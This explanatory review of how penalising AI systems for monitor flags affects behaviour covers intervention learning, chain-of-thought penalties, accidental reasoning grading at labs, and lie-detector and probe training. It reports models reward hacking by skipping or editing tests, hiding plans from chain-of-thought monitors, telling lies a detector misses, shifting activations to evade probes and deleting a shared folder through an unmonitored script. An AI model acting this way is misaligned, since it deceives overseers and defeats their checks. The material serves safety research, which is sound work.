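Training a policy to copy a person's corrections doesn't reward it for escaping notice, because the loss depends only on how closely the policy's actions match the person's. HG-DAgger may leave an unsafe habit in place if the person never catches it, but training won't reinforce the habit for being hard to catch. RLIF rewards the policy only for avoiding takeovers, so it shares the main weakness of a penalty, which is that it can reward unsafe behaviour the person doesn't notice.

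*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this with a simulated lunar lander. A monitor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, the lander learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

They explain this by considering the set of policies that trigger the fewest interventions. If the monitor intervenes on every departure from the best action, the set contains only the best policy. If it intervenes on only one bad action, the set is huge and includes many useless policies. RLIF doesn't favor any policy in the set over another, except that its learning algorithm encourages random actions for exploration.

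Pronovost and colleagues let an earlier policy, usually one trained on demonstrations, make the choice. Their method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), gives each step an expected reward of

−*φ*(*s*, *a*) − *ω* × KL(*π*(*s*) ‖ *π*₀(*s*)).

Here *φ* is the probability of an intervention, *π*₀ is the earlier policy, and KL measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the earlier policy's. Developers call this kind of term KL regularisation. When *ω* is small, avoiding interventions takes priority, and closeness to the earlier policy determines which way of avoiding them is preferred. With the same monitor, RIFT learned to land.

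RIFT also tolerated poor supervision. The table shows success rates from separate lunar lander tests, in which a simulated expert intervened when an action was clearly worse than the best one.

| Supervision | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors (delay test) | 62% | 99% |
| Interventions 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 90% of warranted interventions missed | 45% | 99% |
| False alarm in 90% of good attempts | 67% | 91% |
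| False alarm in 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

The result depends on what the earlier policy knows. When Pronovost and colleagues used an earlier policy that had learned only to avoid interventions, it succeeded about half the time, and RIFT barely changed that. They also found that when the software treated an intervention as the natural end of the task, the policy lost all later reward. It therefore learned to avoid interventions even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated.

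For a single decision, the policy that maximises RIFT's reward has a simple form:

*π*(*a*) is proportional to *π*₀(*a*) × *e*^(−*φ*(*a*)/*ω*).

Suppose a coding agent needs to free some disk space. In 80% of cases it deletes its own temporary files, in 15% it tries to delete a shared folder with a command that the monitor always blocks, and in 5% it deletes that folder through a script that the monitor never catches. As *ω* approaches zero, the blocked command disappears and the other two options keep their relative proportions, which gives 94% for the temporary files and 6% for the script. The unsafe share falls from 20% to 6%, but the monitor will miss all the unsafe deletions that remain. RLIF, with no earlier policy to guide it, would choose each unblocked option half the time.

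### Agents that are blocked without a correction

When Anthropic's classifier refuses a command, the log contains no correction to copy. Of these methods, RIFT comes closest to fitting this case, because it requires only a record that the monitor stopped the policy. Developers also already fine-tune language models with an objective of the same form, a reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. But Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT only on simulated vehicles and robots, where the earlier policy had learned from a competent expert. A coding agent's earlier policy may include unsafe habits that the monitor misses, and the KL penalty would help to preserve them.

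Somebody has to check the agent's next attempt before it can serve as a correction, even if the monitor lets it through. In the disk-space example, if the agent simply tries again until something passes, it will end up deleting its own files 94% of the time and running the script 6% of the time, the same split as before. Training it to copy these attempts would teach it whatever gets past the monitor, including the script. A refusal message that explains the problem may improve the second attempt, but that attempt still has to be checked.

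A person or another model therefore has to write the correction, and choosing the writer and the wording raises further problems. Some sessions may already contain a correction. When Claude Code hands control back after repeated refusals, a user who types the right command supplies one, as the driver does in HG-DAgger. But some users just approve the blocked command, so the developer has to read these entries before using them as corrections.

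Once a correction exists, HG-DAgger's method applies almost unchanged. The developer gives the model the session up to the blocked command and trains it to produce the better command. EIL is harder to adapt because its imitation loss compares the person's action with every alternative. The scale-model car had only 64 possible manoeuvres, but nobody can list every command a coding agent might write.

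DAgger's argument about error growth also applies to an agent that runs 100 commands in a session, so the developer should add corrections to the agent's own sessions instead of relying on flawless examples. The developer also needs to collect new corrections after each round of retraining, because each round changes which situations the agent reaches.

The person writing the correction may also know something that the agent doesn't. Kelly and colleagues make this point about drivers, who can see more than the policy's sensors detect. Suppose a reviewer replaces a command that deletes a folder with a harmless one because they know that coworkers still use the folder. If nothing in the session shows that the folder is in use, the agent can't learn when to make that choice. It may learn to avoid deleting folders altogether, even when users ask it to.

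## Penalising a language model for what a monitor reads in its reasoning

A log of blocked commands seldom shows why a coding agent proposed them, but the agent's chain of thought sometimes does. A model may write that the user hasn't authorised a deletion and that it will go ahead anyway. A monitor can flag that sentence, and the developer can penalise the model for writing it, hoping the model will stop taking unsafe actions if it stops planning them.

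*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (March 2025), reports a test of this idea at OpenAI. The researchers first measured how much the reasoning helps a monitor. OpenAI was training its most advanced model of the time on programming tasks, and GPT-4o, a weaker model, checked that model's work for reward hacking. The model in training had discovered two hacks that worked on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and skipping tests. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers could compare GPT-4o's verdicts with the search results.

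| What GPT-4o could see | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both hacks | Share of flags that matched either hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. The reasoning is informative partly because it helps produce the action. A model that writes that it will skip the tests is then more likely to skip them.

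### Adding the monitor to the reward

Baker and colleagues used a less advanced reasoning model for the penalty experiment. Each task gave it a small codebase with some failing tests, and it earned the reward if every test passed. The prompt told the model not to edit the tests, but it could. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test with the model's edits to the tests in place, but failed at least one when they undid those edits. This method misses other ways of cheating, so the counts are minimums.

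In the first run, the monitor did not affect the reward. The model cheated more and more as training went on, and was open about it. By halfway through, GPT-4o could catch almost all the cheating from the reasoning alone.

In the second run, the model earned the reward only if the tests passed and GPT-4o did not flag its reasoning. This model solved more tasks honestly than the first one throughout training, and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and GPT-4o's recall fell almost to zero. The reasoning now looked like ordinary work on the problem, even when the model went on to edit a test so that it always passed.

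A calculation with invented numbers shows why a penalty could have both effects. Suppose the model can solve 30% of tasks honestly, cheating always passes the tests, and GPT-4o flags 95% of the cheating that the model announces in its reasoning. If we ignore false alarms, the average rewards are:

- Announced cheating: 0.05
- Honest work: 0.30
- Unannounced cheating: close to 1

The reward is highest for unannounced cheating, lower for honest work, and lowest for announced cheating. At first the model usually writes about a hack before carrying it out, so penalising the plan also suppresses the hack. With more training, the model learns to hack without writing out the plan. This explanation fits the order of events in the experiment, but Baker and colleagues did not test it.

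They did compare the penalty with simply blocking flagged work. For each task, a model wrote up to 32 solutions and submitted the first one that GPT-4o accepted. Early in training, the penalised model submitted more honest solutions than the unpenalised one and about the same number of cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through, the penalised model's rate of submitted cheating began to rise quickly, so a developer who used the penalty would have ended up with a system that often cheated unnoticed. The unpenalised model's rate stayed low, but by the middle of training GPT-4o often rejected all 32 of its attempts, so a developer who only blocked flagged work would often have had no solution to submit.

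Stopping after a quarter of the training would have given the developer the benefit without most of the harm. Baker and colleagues could find that point because they had a separate test for cheating. Most tasks have no such test, and the monitor's verdicts would have shown only improvement. Baker and colleagues suggest not penalising the reasoning and accepting a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model or higher running costs.

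### A monitor that could not see the actions

Levy's argument concerned this penalty experiment, in which GPT-4o read the reasoning but not the actions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple got through only because the monitor could not see the actions. They left the actions out to isolate the penalty's effect on the reasoning, and say that a developer would more naturally show the monitor everything.

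The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the model would have cheated under a monitor that saw both. It also leaves open Levy's suggestion that honest work might then be easier than disguising both. Baker and colleagues also note that a model may need to write out its reasoning to carry out more complicated hacks, which would make them harder to hide. They expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it out.

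The objection does not affect the finding that the reasoning stopped being useful evidence. Even a monitor that sees everything would then have to rely on the actions, and in the earlier comparison GPT-4o caught only 60% of hacks from actions and outputs. If the same figures applied, the share of missed hacks would rise from 5% to 40%. Those figures come from a different model with different hacks, so they are only a rough guide to how much detection a developer would lose.

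### Google's accidental penalty

Google found a similar effect in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

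If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer tracking the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the total number of hacks had risen and most still left some trace in the reasoning.

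Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Hacking language stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking. Hacking also increased in OpenAI's run without a penalty, because the tests rewarded it.

### Learned silence on new tasks

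In 2026, another group of researchers tested whether penalising reasoning only on certain tasks confines the damage to those tasks. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's own opinion. The prompt told the model to ignore this information, but training rewarded the answer that the information favoured. A language model then penalised any sign that the model being trained had used the leaked information, either in its reasoning or, in other runs, in a summary written afterwards.

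In each run, the researchers trained models on three of four kinds of question, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and tested them on the fourth. They also tested each model on medical questions where the user held a dangerous false belief. When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models hacked almost every time on the training tasks and the monitor flagged almost nothing. The models continued to hack on the new tasks, and the monitor again flagged almost nothing.

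These results are less uniform than that summary suggests. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds and published graphs of the clearest cases. Special tags marked the leaked information during training. When the researchers instead worked it into ordinary sentences without tags, the larger model's silence carried over to two of the four held-out tasks. The questions were also easy to hack without written reasoning, and training rewarded hacking throughout, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often this would happen in commercial training.

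This is still a reason to be careful with a narrow penalty. If a developer penalises an agent's reasoning about database commands, the agent's reasoning may also become less open about file deletions, which the developer was relying on a monitor to catch from that reasoning.

### When the penalty applies only to the output

The same study found silent reasoning on new tasks even when the penalty applied only to the summary. In one medical case, a model trained this way chose the user's mistaken treatment for a burn over the correct one, without revealing in its reasoning that it was following the user's belief. Drori and colleagues had already found that output penalties had this effect on the training tasks, and they call it feedback spillover.

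The causes are easier to see in the training update. Let *c* be the reasoning, *o* the output and *H*(*o*) the penalty for that output. In a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the penalty contributes

−*H*(*o*) × [∇ log *π*(*c*) + ∇ log *π*(*o* | *c*)],

where ∇ log *π* is the change to the model's parameters that most increases the log-probability of the text. The minus sign makes penalised text less likely. The first term acts on the reasoning, although the penalty never looked at it. Suppose two lines of reasoning both lead to a right answer worth 1 point. One mentions a hint, and the output then repeats the mention 60% of the time. The other leaves the hint out, and the output mentions it 10% of the time. With a penalty of 1 for each mention, the open reasoning earns 0.4 on average and the silent reasoning earns 0.9, so training makes silence more common. Drori and colleagues call this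 conditional spillover.

The second term acts on the output, but the same parameters produce the reasoning, so the reasoning can change too, an effect called parametric spillover.

Drori and colleagues tried one remedy for each cause. Reward targeting removes the output penalty from the update to the reasoning, so both lines of reasoning in the example earn 1. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so that training the output model does not change the reasoning model. They tested the remedies separately and together in three environments, averaging ten runs for each result.

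| Task | What the penalty targeted in the output | Effect on the reasoning | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle whose answer is stored in the program that checks it | Mentions of that program | Fewer mentions, though the model still took its answers from the program | Mentions returned and the reward stayed high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded form vanished | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
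| Question with the answer given in a hint | Mentions of the hint | Fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions returned, but the reward fell almost to zero |

The polynomial task is not a true case of obfuscation, because no penalised behaviour remains hidden. The penalty targeted writing out the expanded derivative, and a model that leaves it out of both the reasoning and the output has stopped doing that. Drori and colleagues accept this and treat the task as an example of an output penalty changing how a model reasons.

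In the other two tasks the researchers chose the answers at random, so the model could score highly only by using the program or the hint. The evidence for obfuscation therefore comes from two environments, and the combined remedy worked without a serious loss of reward in only one of them. Those environments also gave the model no honest way to earn the reward, which is the conflict that Kaufmann and colleagues describe. An agent that could free disk space safely could give up the unsafe command, and its reasoning might then change because its plan had changed.

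A penalty for violations may also distort a model's reasoning so that it treats a safety rule as an obstacle to get round. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If violations still earn more reward on average after the penalties, training can reinforce this kind of reasoning without grading it, because it leads to the actions that earn more. Neither of the remedies that Drori and colleagues tried would remove this incentive, because it comes from the task reward as well as the penalty.

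### What developers do, and what went wrong

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all try not to reward or penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, but all three have done so by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's small run as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write there.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call the monitorability of a model's reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Yet when OpenAI built a system to search past training runs for graded reasoning, it found that in part of the training for several released models, the language models that scored the work could also read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could read the reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts.

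OpenAI concluded that this probably did little harm, and *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees. Redwood considered two main pieces of evidence. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. The models' results on a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from reasoning, also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

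The reviewer said this removed about 80% of the extra concern from the accident. The remaining concern is about rare effects that neither measurement would detect. Suppose a model mentioned a power-seeking goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader penalised only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. A monitor would probably still catch it planning a harmful action, but the developer would have lost an early sign of the unsafe tendency. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that training had suppressed this kind of admission.

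Anthropic disclosed a larger leak in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company says it does not train against monitors that read reasoning or internal activations, with two exceptions. First, filters that could see the reasoning selected some of the example transcripts, which came from earlier models. Second, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all of them in computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

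Anthropic does not know how much the leak changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test called SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the leak, because the models differ in many other ways. Given the experiments on learned silence, a developer also can't assume that a leak confined to three kinds of task affects only those tasks.

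Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier accidents of this kind. An error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes to grading, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also open to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

Redwood argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have exposed the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this, since 100 samples would all miss an error of that size only about 1 time in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). But the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A developer can search for rare leaks automatically by changing only the reasoning in a transcript and checking whether the reward changes.

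The problem continued in later models. Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the investment platform Webull. Anthropic aims to bring this below 0.1% with new controls.

Preventing leaks doesn't remove habits a model has picked up from its predecessors. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and that chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood's reviewer thinks inherited habits and spillover from outputs could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading.

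### Control over reasoning

A model can hide a plan from a monitor only if it can control what it writes while it reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little of this control. Researchers measure it by telling a model how to write its reasoning and checking whether it complies.

OpenAI's later results are less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over its reasoning. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture also let models solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can read a model, since a model that can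 disguise its reasoning may never do so. It still expects more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

Some released models already show signs of this. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

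A developer can therefore make the reasoning somewhat less useful to a monitor without penalising the reasoning itself. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers of the most advanced models consider how each development decision affects monitoring. Penalising blocked commands is such a decision, because it adds reinforcement learning and because a penalty on outputs can also change the reasoning.

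Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which is the average of

log₂ *π*(*o* | *c*) − log₂ *π*(*o*),

where *π*(*o*) is the probability of the output when the reasoning is unknown. If an output has a probability of 50% without the reasoning and 90% with it, the reasoning contributes log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. An empty remark that leaves the probability at 50% contributes nothing. The method needs no monitor, so the model gains nothing by looking safe.

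Bakker and Anwar tested this method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the method also made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses. However, a model could in principle score well on mutual information by writing in a private code that people can't read, so a developer using the method would still need to check that a separate monitor could understand the reasoning.

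## Penalising flagged outputs and internal states

A developer can penalise a model for flagged outputs, such as blocked commands, or for what a probe detects in its activations, without penalising its reasoning. These penalties have made some models more honest and led others to evade the monitor. One set of experiments produced both results with the same model and task.

### Training with a lie detector

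In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran those experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, with about 65,000 questions. Each question comes with background facts, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts the facts. In one example, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the background facts include an incident in which the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children.

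The set-up imitated a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers preferred a lie they didn't notice, while careful, more expensive reviewers preferred the truth. The lie detector, a probe trained on 5% of the examples, decided which answers the careful reviewers checked. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. Simulated reviewers used these values to choose one answer from each pair, and the model learned from their choices. The probe read the original model's activations throughout, so the model in training could evade it only by changing its words.

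Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy, so the model writes new answers during training, eight to each question. A second network, trained on the reviewers' choices, scores the answers, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy and trains the model on the stored pairs of answers instead of new ones.

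| Training | Detector's recall | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises these FAR.AI experiments. Lying jumped to more than 85% of answers once recall fell below about 70%, but only with GRPO. With DPO, lying stayed below 25% at any realistic level of recall. The essay applies the 25% figure to all the honest conditions, but Cundy and Gleave give it only for DPO.

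The result at 57% recall is surprising, because the average rewards favoured honesty. If a detector with recall *p* catches lies at random, a lie is worth

2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*,

which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever *p* is above one third. At 57% recall, a lie would be worth only 0.29. The model lied in 93% of its answers anyway, because it had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. Almost all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold. Many still scored higher than truthful answers do, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them at the cost of more false alarms.

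### Errors the policy can learn

The calculation fails because the detector's misses followed a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct, and systematic if it also depends on something in the question or the answer, such as a phrase or a format. A policy can learn to exploit only systematic errors, by producing whatever triggers them.

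They tested the difference by training small models to add and subtract decimals, with errors planted in the program that checked their answers. A wrong answer that the checker accepts corresponds to an unsafe action that a monitor misses. When the errors were random, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate.

Planting a systematic error did more damage. In two of the runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, with a different word in each run. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with one planted word and 0.6% with the other. The first word fitted easily into a sound calculation, whereas the second usually appeared in answers where the model instead wrote computer code and made up the result.

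Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger *t*, it is

*C*(*t*) = average of *A*\*(*y*) over the outputs *y* that contain *t*,

where *A*\*(*y*) is how much better *y* is than the model's other attempts at the same question, judged by a correct checker. If a trigger is common at the start and *C*(*t*) is negative, training reinforces bad answers and accuracy collapses. If *C*(*t*) is positive, the trigger spreads along with good answers until the checker accepts everything, and the model then stops improving. A trigger that is rare and has a negative *C*(*t*) tends to die out before it does any harm.

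The overall error rate can therefore mislead a developer who is choosing between monitors. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that fell within a certain distance of the right one. When it accepted only the overestimates or only the underestimates within that range, it made fewer errors at the start of training, but the final model was less accurate.

Systematic false alarms did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A monitor that flags some harmless habit of a coding agent may have a similar effect, and the developer would see fewer flags even though safety had not changed.

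Wong and colleagues found the same contrast between random and systematic errors in monitors for reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on their coding task ten times with each monitor, using a different random seed each time, which mainly changed the order of the problems. They counted a run as a failure if hacks outnumbered correct solutions or the share of correct solutions fell below half its starting level. When they simply penalised each flag from a probe or from the Qwen3 235B judge, most runs failed.

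They then tried simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made their errors at random. Both suppressed hacking and improved the model's coding at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% monitor, honest attempts were worth more on average than hacks (1.25 points against 0.8), but with the 70% monitor they were not. The 70% monitor's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.40, almost the same as the real probe's 0.41. Where it outperformed the probe, this was probably because its errors had no pattern to exploit.

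Checking the results with a different judge helps less than a developer might hope. On three of the runs trained against the Qwen3 235B judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30%, 33% and 34%. These estimates are rough because they come from so few runs, and the true drop for the least affected judge could be anywhere from 12% to 48%. But other evidence also suggests that judges share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading judges carried about as much information as those of two independent judges.

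A trusted check can help even if the developer can run it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one every tenth training step, and this largely fixed the runs in which the model had stopped improving. The runs that collapsed needed the correct checker every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

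### Exploration and distance from the starting model

The gap between GRPO and DPO arises mainly because training can reward an undetected lie only after the model has produced one. GRPO samples many answers from the model and reinforces those that score well, so training can find a kind of lie that escapes detection and refine it. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers for each question. As the detector's recall fell, the DPO models lied more often, but only gradually and roughly in line with how often the reviewers preferred lies overall. The models had apparently learned that reviewers sometimes prefer lies, but not which lies escape detection.

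A detector with high recall also makes it harder to learn how to evade it. If it catches 95% of lies, the training data contain few undetected ones, so the network that scores the model's answers has little chance to learn what those lies have in common. When Cundy and Gleave gave that network more precise information about which lies had gone undetected, the models needed a more accurate detector to stay honest. More capable models may also need a more accurate detector, because they can learn a pattern from fewer examples.

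The remaining factor is KL regularisation, which keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself. The best policy has a simple form, as it does in RIFT, the method for learning from takeovers. Its probability for each answer *y* is the earlier version's probability multiplied by *e*^(*R*(*y*)/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here *R*(*y*) is the reward and *β* is the weight of the KL term.

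Suppose the earlier version tells an undetectable lie once in 1,000 answers and otherwise tells the truth, and the rewards are 2 and 1 as before. If *β* is 0.5, the best policy lies in 0.7% of its answers. If *β* is 0.2, it lies in 13%, and if *β* is 0.1, in 96%. A moderate change in *β* can therefore determine whether the best policy mostly tells the truth or mostly lies.

In the experiments, *β* mattered much more when the detector's recall was about 70% than when it was about 90%. At 70% recall, a *β* below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while raising *β* reduced lying towards zero. At very low values of *β*, the answers also became repetitive, with the model filling in one stock template. DPO models rarely lied, whatever the value of *β*.

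KL regularisation keeps a model honest only if the earlier version used as its reference was honest. Llama had already been through honesty training, and the reference version that Cundy and Gleave used seldom lied.

### Changing the words or changing the activations

A probe that reads the activations of the model in training gives the model a second way to evade it. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, studied this with a coding task in which models learned to hack by writing the expected test results into their programs. They penalised the models when a probe detected deception, and they distinguish three outcomes:

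- **Honest:** the model solves the problem without hacking.
- **Obfuscated policy:** the model hacks, but writes text that the probe doesn't flag, typically by including a justification for the hack.
- **Obfuscated activations:** the model hacks and writes deceptive text, but its activations no longer trigger the probe.

They argue that an ordinary penalty encourages only the obfuscated policy. The reason lies in how reinforcement learning uses the probe's score. Let *s*(*y*) be the score for output *y*, and *λ* the weight of the penalty. The gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

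*λ* × average of [*s*(*y*) × ∇ log *π*(*y*)] + *λ* × average of [∇*s*(*y*)].

The first part changes how likely the model is to write each output, and the second changes the activations that accompany a given output. Policy-gradient algorithms, including GRPO, treat the score as a fixed number and use only the first part. In experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, activations drifted away from what the probe detected whether or not there was a penalty.

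*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training that does use the second part. With a fixed probe, two small models quickly learned to shift their activations across the probe's boundary. The training loss fell to zero, but the models' answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

Updating the probe after every training step gave much better results. In the same paper's tests of honesty under pressure, Qwen3-14B improved from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and kept its general abilities. New probes fitted after training could still tell honest answers from dishonest ones almost perfectly. This is some evidence against Neel Nanda's worry, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, that regular retraining would produce models no probe can read. But the new probes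 learned from the same kind of data as the ones used in training, so a probe for some other sign of deception might do worse. The harmfulness results were less clear, because the models almost never refused a request outright and many of their answers were garbled.

Wong and colleagues disagree with Taufeeque and colleagues about ordinary penalties. To separate the two kinds of evasion, they fed the same text to the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores. In the runs with a probe penalty, the model first learned to write hacks that the probe already missed. Once hacking was common, the model's activations also shifted. The shift was largest at the layer the probe read, smaller at a nearby layer, and absent or reversed at the other three layers they checked, which is hard to explain as general drift.

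Ordinary training can change a model's activations even without a penalty. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Nabi that GRPO rotates the direction a probe relies on, but that a refitted probe stays accurate. It also reports that after the training in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, refitted probes for the coding task still separated hacked programs from honest ones, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. If a probe stops flagging anything, the developer should therefore refit it on checked examples before drawing conclusions about the model.

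Wong and colleagues found that even a probe built for the exact hack didn't reliably prevent the activations from shifting. They trained the probe on outputs from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, no run failed and the activations didn't shift. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as far as they had with an ordinary probe.

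### How strong to make the penalty

A weak penalty may have no effect. Wong and colleagues measured a penalty's strength as its average size relative to the task reward in the first 20 training steps, before hacking took hold. They varied the strength by changing the penalty's weight, the monitor's threshold, and whether the penalty was fixed or grew with the monitor's score. With light or infrequent penalties, the model learned to hack without learning to evade the monitor, because hacking still earned enough reward.

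Stronger penalties led to fewer failed runs (correlation −0.65). They were also associated with larger shifts in activations, but much more weakly (absolute correlation 0.24).

In the worst cases, the penalty outweighed the task reward. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem and none is correct. The monitor wrongly flags 15 of them, so each earns 0.5 points for code that runs, minus a penalty of 3. The last is a worthless program that the monitor doesn't flag, so it keeps its 0.5. GRPO compares attempts within the group, so it reinforces the worthless program. When the penalty grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs degenerated in roughly this way. Such collapses were otherwise rare, with 12 in a total of 670 runs.

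Cundy and Gleave saw a related problem with false alarms. In their main experiments, careful reviewers checked every flagged answer, so a false alarm cost money but didn't distort the training. In a cheaper version, they treated every flagged answer as a lie. Lying fell as the detector's recall rose towards 90%, then increased again as the detector began to flag many truthful answers. They describe these results as preliminary, but the cheaper version is closer to what happens when a developer penalises every override automatically.

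Screening avoids some of this pressure because it leaves flagged samples out of the update, so lowering a sample's score only lets the model learn from it. In the coding task, screening with a probe completely prevented the shift in activations, but it did not prevent all hacking, because hacks the probe missed stayed in the training data and earned full reward. With judges, screening was no better than a penalty.

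*Drop the Act* (2026) reports a similar result for probes. Its probe detects reasoning that a model writes for show after it has settled on an answer. Training on samples filtered with this probe made such reasoning less common, and the probe ranked the model's outputs as accurately as it had before training.

Screening was not safe with perfect labels either. Wong and colleagues removed every true hack from training, and the model still started hacking in four runs out of ten. They counted a sample as a hack only if the model replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Samples where it replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in training and earned a reward, which reinforced replacing tests. A monitor used for screening therefore has to flag the risky behaviour itself, even when that behaviour does no harm.

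### Redesigned monitors on two more tasks

Wong and colleagues used these findings to redesign monitors for two other tasks. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered patients' medical questions, and half the prompts ended by suggesting a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. In the second, the model wrote short biographies and earned points for accuracy, quality and the number of facts, with the number of facts counting double. The model learned to agree with patients in the first task and to invent facts in the second.

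The redesign lowered each monitor's threshold so that it caught more hacks, and it made the training problems easier. It also replaced the judge with a more capable one and used the probes for screening instead of penalties.

| Task | Monitor | Change in hacking compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
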